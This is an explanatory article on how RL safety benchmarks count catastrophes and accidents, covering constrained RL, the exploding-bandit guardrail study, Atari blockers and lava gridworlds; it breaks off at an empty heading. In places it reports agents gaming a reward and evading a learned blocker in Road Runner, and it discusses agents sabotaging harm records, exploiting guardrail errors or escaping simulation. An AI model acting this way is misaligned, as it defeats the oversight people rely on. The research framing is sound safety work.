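# Catastrophe and accident rates as safety measures in bandit, gridworld and highway driving benchmarks

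## What catastrophe and accident rates measure

A catastrophe rate, or accident rate, is how often an automated decision-maker causes a specified harm during a test. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, often report such a rate as their main evidence that one program is safer than another. A result such as "4% of runs ended in a crash" depends on what researchers choose to count and what they divide by, and these choices differ between studies.

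### Agents, rewards and the kinds of test

The *agent* is the learning program. At each time step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end. In a driving task, an episode might end when the car reaches the end of the road, runs out of time or crashes.

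The simplest tests are *bandit* problems, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions ("arms") with uncertain rewards. Its choices don't change its surroundings, so any harm must come directly from the action. A *gridworld* is a small simulated world of square cells in which one or more agents move one cell at a time. Harm there often means entering a dangerous cell, such as one containing lava. Driving simulators add speed, steering and other vehicles, and harm usually means a collision.

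Test designers stipulate all of these harms, and a *catastrophe* is whatever outcome they declare unacceptable. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) were unusually open about this in *Trial without Error*. They trained agents on Atari games, where, they pointed out, nobody minds if an agent dies millions of times while it learns, so they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the ordinary game. Defining catastrophes this way makes the rate easy to measure, but readers can't tell from the word alone how bad the outcome would be anywhere else.

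### Why safety gets a score of its own

Subtracting points for harm, the obvious way to teach an agent caution, works only if the penalty is large enough. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot-navigation tests, illustrates the problem with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If, to use invented numbers, a trip earns 10 and a collision costs 50, a reckless driver who completes 20 trips with one collision nets 150, while a careful driver who completes 10 trips with none nets 100. Training on reward therefore favours the reckless driver. A fine above 100 would reverse the order, but that figure depends on how many extra trips reckless driving allows, which is known only after training. The total is also hard to interpret, because a score of 100 could come from ten trips without a collision or fifteen trips with one.

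Ray, Achiam and Amodei made the argument more generally in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that release. A designer cannot work out the right penalty for a safety requirement before running the learning algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. They added that a fixed penalty does not account for the harm an agent does while learning, even if the final policy turns out well.

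Even a very large penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues set the penalty in *Pong* higher than the most the agent could gain in an episode, and the catastrophe rate still levelled off above zero. The agent kept forgetting how bad the outcome was and had to cause it again to relearn.

The usual remedy is a second account. At each step the agent may incur a *cost*, a penalty count kept apart from the reward, and the designer sets a *cost budget* $d$, a limit on the expected total cost per episode. The agent's problem is then

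$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy would produce. (Many authors also give later steps less weight, which makes no difference to the points below.) *ActSafe* (2024) describes about the simplest instance: a robot earns more reward the nearer it is to its target and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. One common family of algorithms raises the price of cost while the agent is over budget and lowers it again when the agent is under. The designer picks the outcome and leaves the price to training.

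*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of fast simulated robot tasks, counts a policy as safe if its total cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. A policy with an average of 20 passes whether it incurs a cost of 20 in every episode or nothing in four episodes out of five and 100 in the fifth. The *violation rate*, the share of episodes that break the limit, is 0% in the first case and 20% in the second.

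The size of the cost limit matters too. On two of the eight *CRAX* tasks, at the easiest level, an agent trained without regard for cost still finished within the limit of 25, so meeting the limit there took no safety training. Reporting reward alongside cost also shows how much reward is lost when an agent is made safer. Ray and colleagues averaged results over 18 test environments and found that their safest type of agent had about 25% of its unconstrained counterpart's cost per step, on one measure, and only 24% of its reward. That agent may be safer partly because it is more skilled and partly because it does less, and the cost figure alone cannot separate the two.

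### Harmful events divided by exposure

Every rate in this literature has the same form:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{number of harmful events}}{\text{exposure}}$$

*Exposure* is the amount of activity during which harm could occur. Both halves of the fraction leave room for choice.

Two papers that report a violation rate count different events as violations. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode if the agents incur any safety penalty at any moment. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts an episode only if its total cost exceeds the budget, and it uses episodes from training instead of from a test afterwards. With a budget of 25, an episode with a total cost of 10 is a violation under the first rule but not under the second.

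Neither catastrophe rates nor accident rates measure severity. An episode with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 260 each add one to the count. The *ADRC Lagrangian* paper therefore also reports the average amount by which violating episodes exceed the budget. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest violation in any test episode, which seems the more useful supplement if the concern is a rare and very bad outcome.

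The meaning of an accident rate also depends on whether a crash ends the episode. If it does, as in many driving tests, an episode contains at most one crash and the rate per episode is a probability. If the episode continues, a single bad run can contribute dozens of events. Ending the episode also reduces exposure, since a car that crashes at the first bend cannot crash at the second.

The percentage of episodes with a crash depends heavily on episode length. A policy with a constant 0.1% chance of crashing at each step crashes in about 4% of 40-step episodes and about 63% of 1,000-step episodes. Comparing crash percentages between two benchmarks is therefore close to meaningless without the episode lengths.

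Dividing by steps avoids that problem. Saunders and colleagues did so for the game *Road Runner*, where a learned safeguard cut deaths from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. Ray and colleagues recommended a *cost rate*, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) lists it among the metrics in existing benchmarks. Ray and colleagues called the choice "potentially controversial" but defended it because a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened and because it allows comparison between training runs of different lengths. Multiplying the rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode, which can be compared with the budget. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the cost rate has to stay at or below 0.025. They also acknowledged that a very long run can average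 away a very unsafe start, and that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

When a benchmark has several agents, the accident rate can be calculated per episode or per agent. If exactly one agent in a team of four has an accident in every episode, the rate is 25% per agent and 100% per episode. If all four have accidents in a quarter of the episodes and none do in the rest, both rates are 25%.

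For cars the natural alternative to the episode is distance, and here the choice can reverse a ranking. Consider two driving policies, each with 500 test episodes:

| | Crashes | Length of an episode | Total distance | Crashes per episode | Crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 | 1 km | 500 km | 4% | 0.04 |
| Policy B | 10 | 0.2 km | 100 km | 2% | 0.10 |

Policy B has half as many accidents per episode as policy A, but two and a half times as many per kilometre. Policy A is therefore safer for a journey of fixed length, assuming that the rate per kilometre stays constant over longer drives. The per-episode rate would be the right measure if each episode were a complete task, such as parking the car, and the distance were incidental, but in most driving tests the length of an episode is just a simulator setting.

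Distance is only a rough measure of chances to do harm, because a kilometre of empty road offers few. In *SafeManip*, a study of simulated robot arms, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) divided violations by the number of times a safety rule came into force, for instance when the robot grasped an object that it then had to hold steadily. Unsafe contact was the most common failure by raw count, but its rate per opportunity was about the same as that of unstable release of objects, which had far fewer opportunities to occur.

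On the more complex of their two task suites, the most capable robot policies committed the most violations, perhaps only because they attempted more. Dividing by the number of opportunities also let the researchers test that explanation, and the pattern persisted. However, the comparison rests on five policies and is not statistically significant, and on the simpler suite the more capable policies were safer. Some of the rates exceeded one and can't be read as probabilities, because they count violations per opportunity and a single lapse of kitchen hygiene could lead to several violations before the robot cleaned up.

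### Harm that must not happen even once

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a stricter definition of catastrophe in 2016. He defined it as an event so bad that people will not accept a single occurrence, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, a judge reviews the record of each episode and marks it catastrophic if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. The judge has to consider the situation because, if the world could do anything and the judge looked only at outcomes, no policy could count as safe. Christiano scored a learning algorithm on the probability of catastrophe and, separately, on the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs.

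An average rate is a poor measure of safety in this sense. A policy with a true catastrophe rate of 0.1% per episode would look excellent beside most published results, but it has a more than 99% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over 5,000 episodes. The average also depends on which situations the tester happened to sample, so a policy that reliably fails at one rare kind of junction can have a tiny rate. That policy is unsafe by Christiano's standard, which is why he proposed searching for situations that cause a catastrophe instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample.

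A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost while exceeding that limit in many episodes, as *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows with a toy problem. The agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and then choose again, or it can go right and stop. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only *expected* damage must not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its expected damage is exactly 5, but the chance of six or more units is $(5/6)^6$, about 33%, and around one episode in fifteen brings at least 15 units, three times the limit.

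A stricter formulation, included in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, so a policy with any positive chance of exceeding the limit violates the constraint. A limit on the average cost can also control the chance of any violation if the costs are chosen suitably. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unsafe state a cost slightly below 1 and each safe state a slightly negative cost, chosen so that a total budget of zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to at most some small $\delta$. The chance of entering an unsafe state at all can't be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so it is also at most $\delta$. This bound holds exactly if later steps count in full.

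Limiting the probability that an episode goes wrong does not guarantee the same limit on the average number of unsafe steps. Suppose a policy goes wrong in 1% of episodes and then stays in danger for 50 steps. It meets a 1% limit on the probability, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is 50 times a budget of 0.01. A limit on the average can therefore guarantee the limit on probability, but it also rules out some policies that would have been acceptable.

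### Sampling error and training seeds

A measured rate estimates the rate that an endless test would give, and it is easiest to misread when it is zero. If the true probability of a catastrophe is $p$ per episode, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 500$, this is 5% when $p$ is about 0.6%, so 500 episodes without a catastrophe still allow, at 95% confidence, a true rate of up to about 0.6%. In general, the upper bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 100 test episodes, the default in the *Epigraph Form* paper, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe.

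Counts above zero are uncertain too. In the example of the two drivers, the 95% interval for policy A's 4% runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%, and for policy B's 2% from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The intervals overlap, and the difference per episode falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the claim that B is safer is weaker than it looked, even judged by the per-episode rate. The difference per kilometre is statistically significant.

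These calculations treat the policy as fixed, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Training depends a good deal on chance, which affects the network's starting values, the actions the agent tries and the situations it meets. A *seed* is the number that fixes this randomness, and the same algorithm with a different seed yields a different policy. Suppose a researcher trains ten policies and tests each in 1,000 episodes. Nine never crash and one crashes in 40% of its episodes. The pooled crash rate is 4%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points if all 10,000 episodes are treated as independent. The standard error is 4 points if it is calculated from the ten policies' separate rates. Testing each policy in more episodes would hardly reduce it, because the main uncertainty is how often training produces a policy that crashes, and the researcher has only ten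 training runs from which to estimate that.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses just this design, ten seeds with 1,000 episodes each, and reports the safety rate of the worst seed alongside the pooled one. That is good practice and not a universal one. For a sense of how many seeds a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured the half-width of the 95% interval around the average final score, taking reward and cost together. It was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was *narrower* with three seeds than with 20, since the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not. A small number of seeds can thus give a wrong answer with no outward sign of doubt. (If somebody means to deploy one particular trained policy and never retrain it, the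 other seeds matter much less, and a long test of that policy is the right tool.)

### Three questions about a reported rate

Three questions about a catastrophe or accident rate are easy to confuse: how well the test estimates it, whether it measures the harm the test's designers had in mind, and whether it carries over to other conditions.

More data can make an estimated accident rate more precise, but it can't show whether the cost function covers the relevant harms or whether the result carries over to new settings. In one of the easier *Safety Gym* tasks, the robot incurs no cost for hitting a fragile vase in its way, so a million episodes would measure the cost very precisely without counting those collisions. Ray and colleagues discuss the general problem that someone has to write the cost function and can write it badly. They also shuffled the layout of each task at the start of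 every episode so that an agent could not pass by memorising one route. This tests the agent on new arrangements of familiar obstacles, but not with a new robot or a different kind of obstacle.

All three problems can occur in one experiment. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares a standard constrained agent in a driving simulator with a variant that also learns from a model trained on images and text. At the hardest of three levels, the variant lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. But it incurred no cost and earned almost no reward in 28.6% of its episodes, against 5.2% for the standard agent, which suggests that the car barely moved in those episodes. They came mostly from two of the ten training seeds, so another ten seeds might have given a noticeably different figure. At the easiest level, with only three seeds per method, the variant had a higher catastrophe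 rate than the standard agent, 32.7% against 14.0%.

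## Deaths in an exploding bandit

Catastrophes are easy to count in a bandit problem, where each pull of an arm has one immediate outcome. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built a bandit that can kill the agent and used it to test *guardrails*, programs that check each action before the agent takes it and forbid those that look too dangerous. The motive, Bengio wrote in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, is that safety tests are spot checks, so an agent that passes them may still be dangerous in conditions that nobody tried. A guardrail instead estimates the risk of each action in the situation at hand.

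### Ten arms and a hidden list

Each of the ten arms has ten binary features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's mean reward is the number of rewarded features it has, so an arm with features 1, 4 and 7 has a mean reward of 2 if 4 and 7 are rewarded but 1 is not. Each pull returns the arm's mean reward plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

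The agent starts by treating all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each pull. Because arms share features, pulling one arm also gives evidence about the others. The agent makes up to 25 pulls, choosing arms at random but favoring those with a higher expected reward.

If any single reward exceeds a threshold $E$, the bandit explodes, which kills the agent and ends the episode. The researchers set $E$ to the mean reward of the best arm, so the best arm explodes on half of all pulls. Mean rewards are whole numbers. The table shows how dangerous the other arms are when $E = 4$ and the agent pulls the same arm until it dies or reaches 25 pulls.

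| Mean reward of the arm | Explosion per pull | Death within 25 pulls | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the best arm) | 50% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 98.7% | 19 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% | 38 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 3.3% | 25 |
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.08% | 0 |

The arm that earns the most over an episode kills the agent 44% of the time. Switching to the arm with a mean of 1 cuts deaths to 3.3% but reduces the reward by a little over a third. As with the reckless driver, the riskier choice earns more reward, even though the agent earns nothing after it dies.

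### Four guardrails

Every guardrail in the experiment estimates the probability that an arm will explode and forbids the arm if the estimate exceeds a threshold $C$. If it forbids all ten arms, the episode ends with the agent alive. The guardrails differ in how they make the estimate:

- The *cheating* guardrail uses the probability under the true hidden list. No real guardrail could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
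- The *averaging* guardrail takes the average over all hypotheses about the hidden list, weighted by their current probabilities.
- The *cautious* guardrail, built on the paper's Proposition 4.5, takes the highest probability under any hypothesis that is still plausible.
- A second cautious rule, from Proposition 3.3, finds the hypothesis for which plausibility multiplied by probability of harm is largest, and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm. The proposition assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, which fails here because the agent's choices change as it learns.

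Proposition 4.5 needs an exact meaning for "plausible". Rank the hypotheses from most to least probable. A hypothesis is plausible if its own probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and everything ranked above it. Write $h^*$ for the true hypothesis and $P(h^*)$ for its probability before any data. If $\alpha < \delta P(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every step and for every action:

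$$P(\text{harm} \mid h^*) \;\le\; \max_{\text{plausible } h} P(\text{harm} \mid h).$$

Bad luck in the data can lower the probability of the true hypothesis for a while, but the expected value of 1 divided by that probability never rises. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever becomes large, so the chance that the true hypothesis's probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that far, the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set, and the worst case over that set is at least as bad as the truth.

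### An arm that averaging lets through

Suppose an agent knows that rewards above 4 are fatal and has two hypotheses about an arm. Hypothesis A, with a probability of 90%, gives the arm a mean reward of 0 and practically no chance of exploding. Hypothesis B, with a probability of 10%, gives it a mean of 4 and a 50% chance. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.00003 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05.$$

With $C = 0.1$, the averaging guardrail permits the arm, but the cautious guardrail forbids it. With $\alpha$ at 0.4%, which is low enough for a 95% guarantee whichever hypothesis is true, B easily counts as plausible, so the cautious guardrail's estimate is 50%. The rule from Proposition 3.3 also selects B and forbids the arm.

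Suppose the agent faces 1,000 such arms and its beliefs are well calibrated, so that B is true of 100 of them. The averaging guardrail permits one pull of each arm, and about 50 pulls are fatal, nearly all of them among those 100 arms. The guardrail's 5% estimate is right on average, but the risk is close to zero for 900 arms and five times the limit for the other 100.

However, the cautious guardrail limits what the agent can learn. One pull that returned a reward of 1 would lower the probability of B from 10% to about 0.2%, and the guardrail would then permit the arm, but it forbids that pull. The agent can therefore learn about the arm only from other arms that share its features, and if the guardrail forbids those too, the agent cannot learn about the arm at all.

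### Deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and plotted mean deaths and mean reward for each guardrail at several values of $C$, but did not give the numbers in the text. With the cheating guardrail, no agent died when $C$ was small enough, but the death rate was moderately high at $C = 0.1$. They note that a 10% risk on every pull would compound to about 93% over 25 pulls. The true maximum at that setting is 44%, because the most dangerous arm with a risk below 10% has a 2.3% risk per pull.

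The averaging guardrail also had no deaths at small values of $C$ but had some at larger ones. The theory gives an upper bound on deaths under the cautious guardrail. If $C = 0.01$ and the 95% guarantee holds, every permitted arm explodes on at most 0.13% of pulls, so the agent dies in at most 3.3% of episodes. Cases in which the guarantee fails can add up to 5 percentage points. Bengio described the simulations as consistent with the theory.

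The guarantee is very demanding in this bandit. Each hidden list starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below 1/20,480, and all 1,024 hypotheses are plausible at the start. For any arm, one hypothesis is that the hidden list matches that arm's features exactly. Under that hypothesis, no arm has a higher mean, and this one explodes half the time. If the guardrail calculates the explosion threshold separately under each hypothesis, it forbids all ten arms before the first pull at any $C$ below 0.5. The agent then never dies, but it also never earns anything, which the death count does not show. If the guardrail knows the real threshold, an arm with few features may still pass. Letting the agent play otherwise requires a larger $\alpha$, with a weaker guarantee or none.

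The design also favours averaging. The researchers drew each hidden list from the uniform distribution that the agent starts with, so its beliefs are about as well calibrated as they could be. Over thousands of episodes, the averaged estimate should be roughly right. The cautious guardrail is most useful when an unlikely hypothesis is true, and a mean over 10,000 episodes gives those cases little weight. An agent with badly wrong starting beliefs would have tested the difference better.

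### An exact count of a simple harm

The death count is unusual in measuring the harm itself. Harm in this bandit is defined as a reward above $E$, and the simulator computes every reward, so the count misses no harm and nobody has to judge whether an outcome was bad. The agent doesn't train a neural network, so there is no variation between training runs. The only remaining error is from sampling, and it is small. With 10,000 episodes, a death rate of 44% is accurate to about one percentage point, and by the rule of three a count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.03%.

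The paper explains how this can break down elsewhere. One hypothesis is that a signal marks every harm, and another is that it marks every *recorded* harm. As long as the recording works, both lead to the same predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Their predictions differ only when recording fails, and an agent could have an incentive to make it fail. In the bandit, the harm and its record are the same event.

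The setting leaves out most of what makes harm hard to predict. A pull has no delayed effects, so it can't make a later pull more dangerous in the way that driving too fast into a bend makes the next second more dangerous. There are no other agents whose reactions the guardrail would have to predict. Harm is also a function of reward, so an agent that has learned to predict reward needs to learn nothing more to predict harm, whereas a driving agent could predict its journey time very well and still predict crashes poorly.

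The definition of harm in the exploding bandit is also beyond dispute. In principle, the hypotheses could include different readings of a safety rule written in ordinary language, and the guardrail could then protect against the worst plausible reading. Bengio and colleagues list translating such rules into probabilities as an open problem and consider it impractical for people to label enough examples by hand.

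### Over-caution, computation and missing hypotheses

The first open problem the paper lists is over-caution, or whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without greatly overestimating it. The next is computation. With ten features, a computer can update all 1,024 hypotheses exactly, but with 100 features there would be about $10^{30}$. The paper proposes training a neural network to approximate the probabilities. A second approximation would be needed to find the most alarming plausible hypothesis quickly enough to act on it. The theorem concerns exact probabilities, however, and the paper acknowledges that a network's estimates will contain errors. It leaves open how to prevent the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit those errors.

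Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian methods for avoiding irreversible harm work only if the agent's initial hypotheses include the true model of the world or an approximation to it, and if the updated probabilities are computable. They write that a finite set of possible worlds meets both conditions but is unrealistic in many applications. The exploding bandit has such a set, so its results are not evidence against the objection.

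An example in the appendix to the guardrail paper shows what can happen when the true hypothesis is not among those the agent considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. The paper leaves the bias general, so these figures are only illustrative. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. The agent is 99.98% sure of the first hypothesis whenever heads lead by ten, and equally sure of the second whenever tails lead by ten. With a fair coin, both situations recur forever. If only the second hypothesis implied that some action was dangerous, a guardrail would repeatedly treat the action as almost certainly safe.

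If the data are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution, the probabilities concentrate on the hypotheses that predict the observations best. This is of limited help, because the hypothesis that best predicts ordinary observations can still be wrong about a rare harm.

### Learning which actions are fatal

In the theoretical literature, one proposal is to let an agent learn which actions are catastrophic by trying them where they do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post that develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives the learner an exploration phase in which catastrophes are acceptable because they occur in simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the choices. The learner must then commit to one arm for deployment. Its payoff is the reward minus $p/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability of catastrophe and $\tau$ is a risk tolerance. If $\tau$ is one in a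 million, a certain catastrophe reduces the payoff by a million units.

The difficulty is that a standard bandit algorithm has to sample enough to average out payoffs that range from $-1/\tau$ to the maximum reward $b$. The number of exploration steps, for $K$ arms, a permitted shortfall $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, is then proportional to

$$K\left(b+\frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

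The remedy is to practise on dangerous inputs. For each arm, the learner has a guess about which inputs are likely to lead to catastrophe. It samples inputs according to that guess, corrects for oversampling the dangerous ones, and caps the penalty. In *Online Learning 2* this replaces $1/\tau$ in the formula with $a(b+\epsilon)$, where $a$ measures the quality of the guess, which must give every dangerous input at least $1/a$ of its correct weight. With $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $a = 10$ and $\tau$ at one in a million, the number of steps falls by a factor of about seven billion, ignoring constants.

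The proof also shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen arm's risk of catastrophe per decision is below $\tau(b+\epsilon)$, or about 1.1 in a million in this example. But the learner needs the deployment frequency of each input, its guess must be adequate for every arm, and at least one arm must carry no risk. According to the post, these requirements seem very tricky to meet, and the method fails if the system can escape its simulation, because exploration is then no longer harmless.

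Other work on safe bandits allows mistakes. *Acting Optimistically in Choosing Safe Actions* presents algorithms that are optimistic about both the reward and the risk of untested arms, and that play unsafe arms only a logarithmic number of times in total. That is a good result if an unsafe play causes a small, repairable loss, but in the exploding bandit the first explosion ends the episode.

Plaut and colleagues replace harmless practice with a mentor whom the agent can ask what to do. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product over all $T$ steps is the probability of avoiding it for the whole run. *Regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. A regret close to zero means that the agent is almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run, which is a much stronger condition than a low average rate of catastrophe per step.

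Their first result is negative. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with one safe action out of two, and advice about one section doesn't help in another. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over a long run these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

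The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and that advice for one input is nearly as good for similar inputs. The algorithm mostly follows what it has learned, but it asks for help occasionally at random and whenever an input is unlike any it has asked about. Regret then shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions, while the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, one dimension gives a regret of 0.01 and questions on 10% of steps, while ten dimensions give 0.52 and 72%. For complicated inputs, the guarantee becomes useful only after an extremely long run. Regret is also measured relative to the mentor, so an agent with a dangerous mentor can have zero regret.

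*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain, which always earns 0. Otherwise the agent commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy does well on familiar inputs and that its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. Their algorithm abstains on all inputs beyond a certain distance from the familiar ones. Within that distance, it commits unless the evidence already shows that committing does harm. If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, tends to zero.

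An agent that always commits on its first step lacks this protection, and its expected loss is infinite for some input distributions and rewards. But if every input is far from familiar inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss tends to zero, because the agent cannot find out whether committing is safe without risking disaster. The cautious algorithm's guarantee concerns average reward, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes within the trusted region, though the region's size limits how bad each one can be.

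## Lava cells in gridworlds with one agent

In the exploding bandit, a single pull decides whether the agent dies. An agent that has to walk to a goal can also get into danger through a series of moves, or fail harmlessly by never arriving. A test of such an agent therefore needs to measure at least the share of episodes that end in a catastrophe and the share in which the agent completes the task. The early experiments, from 2017 to 2019, used Atari games and small mazes with a lava cell.

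### One attempt in 100,000 frames

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a game without a single catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it in the person's place for the rest of training. Besides the paddle rule in *Pong*, they counted it as a catastrophe if the agent shot its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders* or lost a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

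Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the blocker caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. The *Pong* blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In *Road Runner*, the death rate never reached zero. Agents can learn to die at a moment that lets them replay part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. An early blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and the death rate stayed very low until, after 16 million frames, the agent found a new version. It went to the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker apparently failed to detect the danger, and waited for its pursuer. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. A test that stopped after 10 million frames would have missed this. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting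 mistakes in the blocker's training data, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also counted attempted catastrophes, because a blocker hides what the agent would otherwise have done. In *Pong*, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames. An episode lasts about 1,000 frames, so this is about once in 100 episodes. The rate seems negligible only when it is given per frame. Over 100 million frames, it would amount to about 1,000 attempts.

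To find out why the attempts continued, the researchers varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Still learning | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 1.2% | 0.4 points |
| Most probable | Yes | 7.9% | 1.7 points |
| Random | No | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Most probable | No | 0% | 0 |

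The catastrophe rate fell to zero only when the agent neither learned nor chose actions at random. While the agent was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%, even after it had mastered the game. A rate measured on a frozen policy therefore poorly predicts the rate for an agent that keeps learning after the test.

A low rate also makes a blocker expensive to train. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 showed a catastrophic action, and the *Pong* blocker needed 120 such examples:

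$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 showed a catastrophic action. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

### Mazes the agent has not seen

Saunders and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same game. *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an agent that avoids lava in the mazes it was trained on also avoids it in new ones. Each maze is a 5 × 5 grid with walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and either event ends the episode. If neither happens within 50 steps, the episode ends with a reward of 0.

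In the *Full* version, the agent sees the whole map. In the *Reveal* version, it starts with part of the map visible and uncovers the rest through a 3 × 3 window as it moves. The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 layouts, then tested them, without further learning, on unseen layouts from the same distribution. Lava, goals and moves worked the same way in the test layouts.

The plain agent was a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible move. At test time it always makes the move with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues compared it with several modified agents, of which two matter most here:

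- The *ensemble* averages the estimates of nine separately trained networks. In one maze, a single network of the nine preferred to step into the lava, but the average did not.
- The *blocking classifier* estimates the probability that a move will cause a catastrophe. If this exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, the agent tries its next-best move, and if no move passes, the episode ends. The classifier needs no human labels, because the agent's own deaths during training supply the examples.

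After training on 1,000 layouts, the plain agent performed almost perfectly on those layouts but still walked into lava in some unseen mazes. Kenton and colleagues plotted the results for the Reveal version as curves, with axes marked up to 9% for catastrophes and from 25% to 75% for solved mazes. Most of the modified agents had fewer catastrophes than the plain one, even with very few training layouts, but the modifications did not eliminate catastrophes.

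Agents solved more mazes in the Full version than in the Reveal version, but their catastrophe rates were similar. This makes sense if the window is centred on the agent, because the agent can then always see any lava in the neighbouring cells, though it has to see further to find the goal.

A thousand layouts is also a small sample, since even without walls there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place the agent, the goal and the lava. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly to new gridworlds of a similar kind after training on 10,000 layouts. So the catastrophe rate in such a test depends on the variety of the training data as well as on the algorithm.

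### Timeouts and blocked moves

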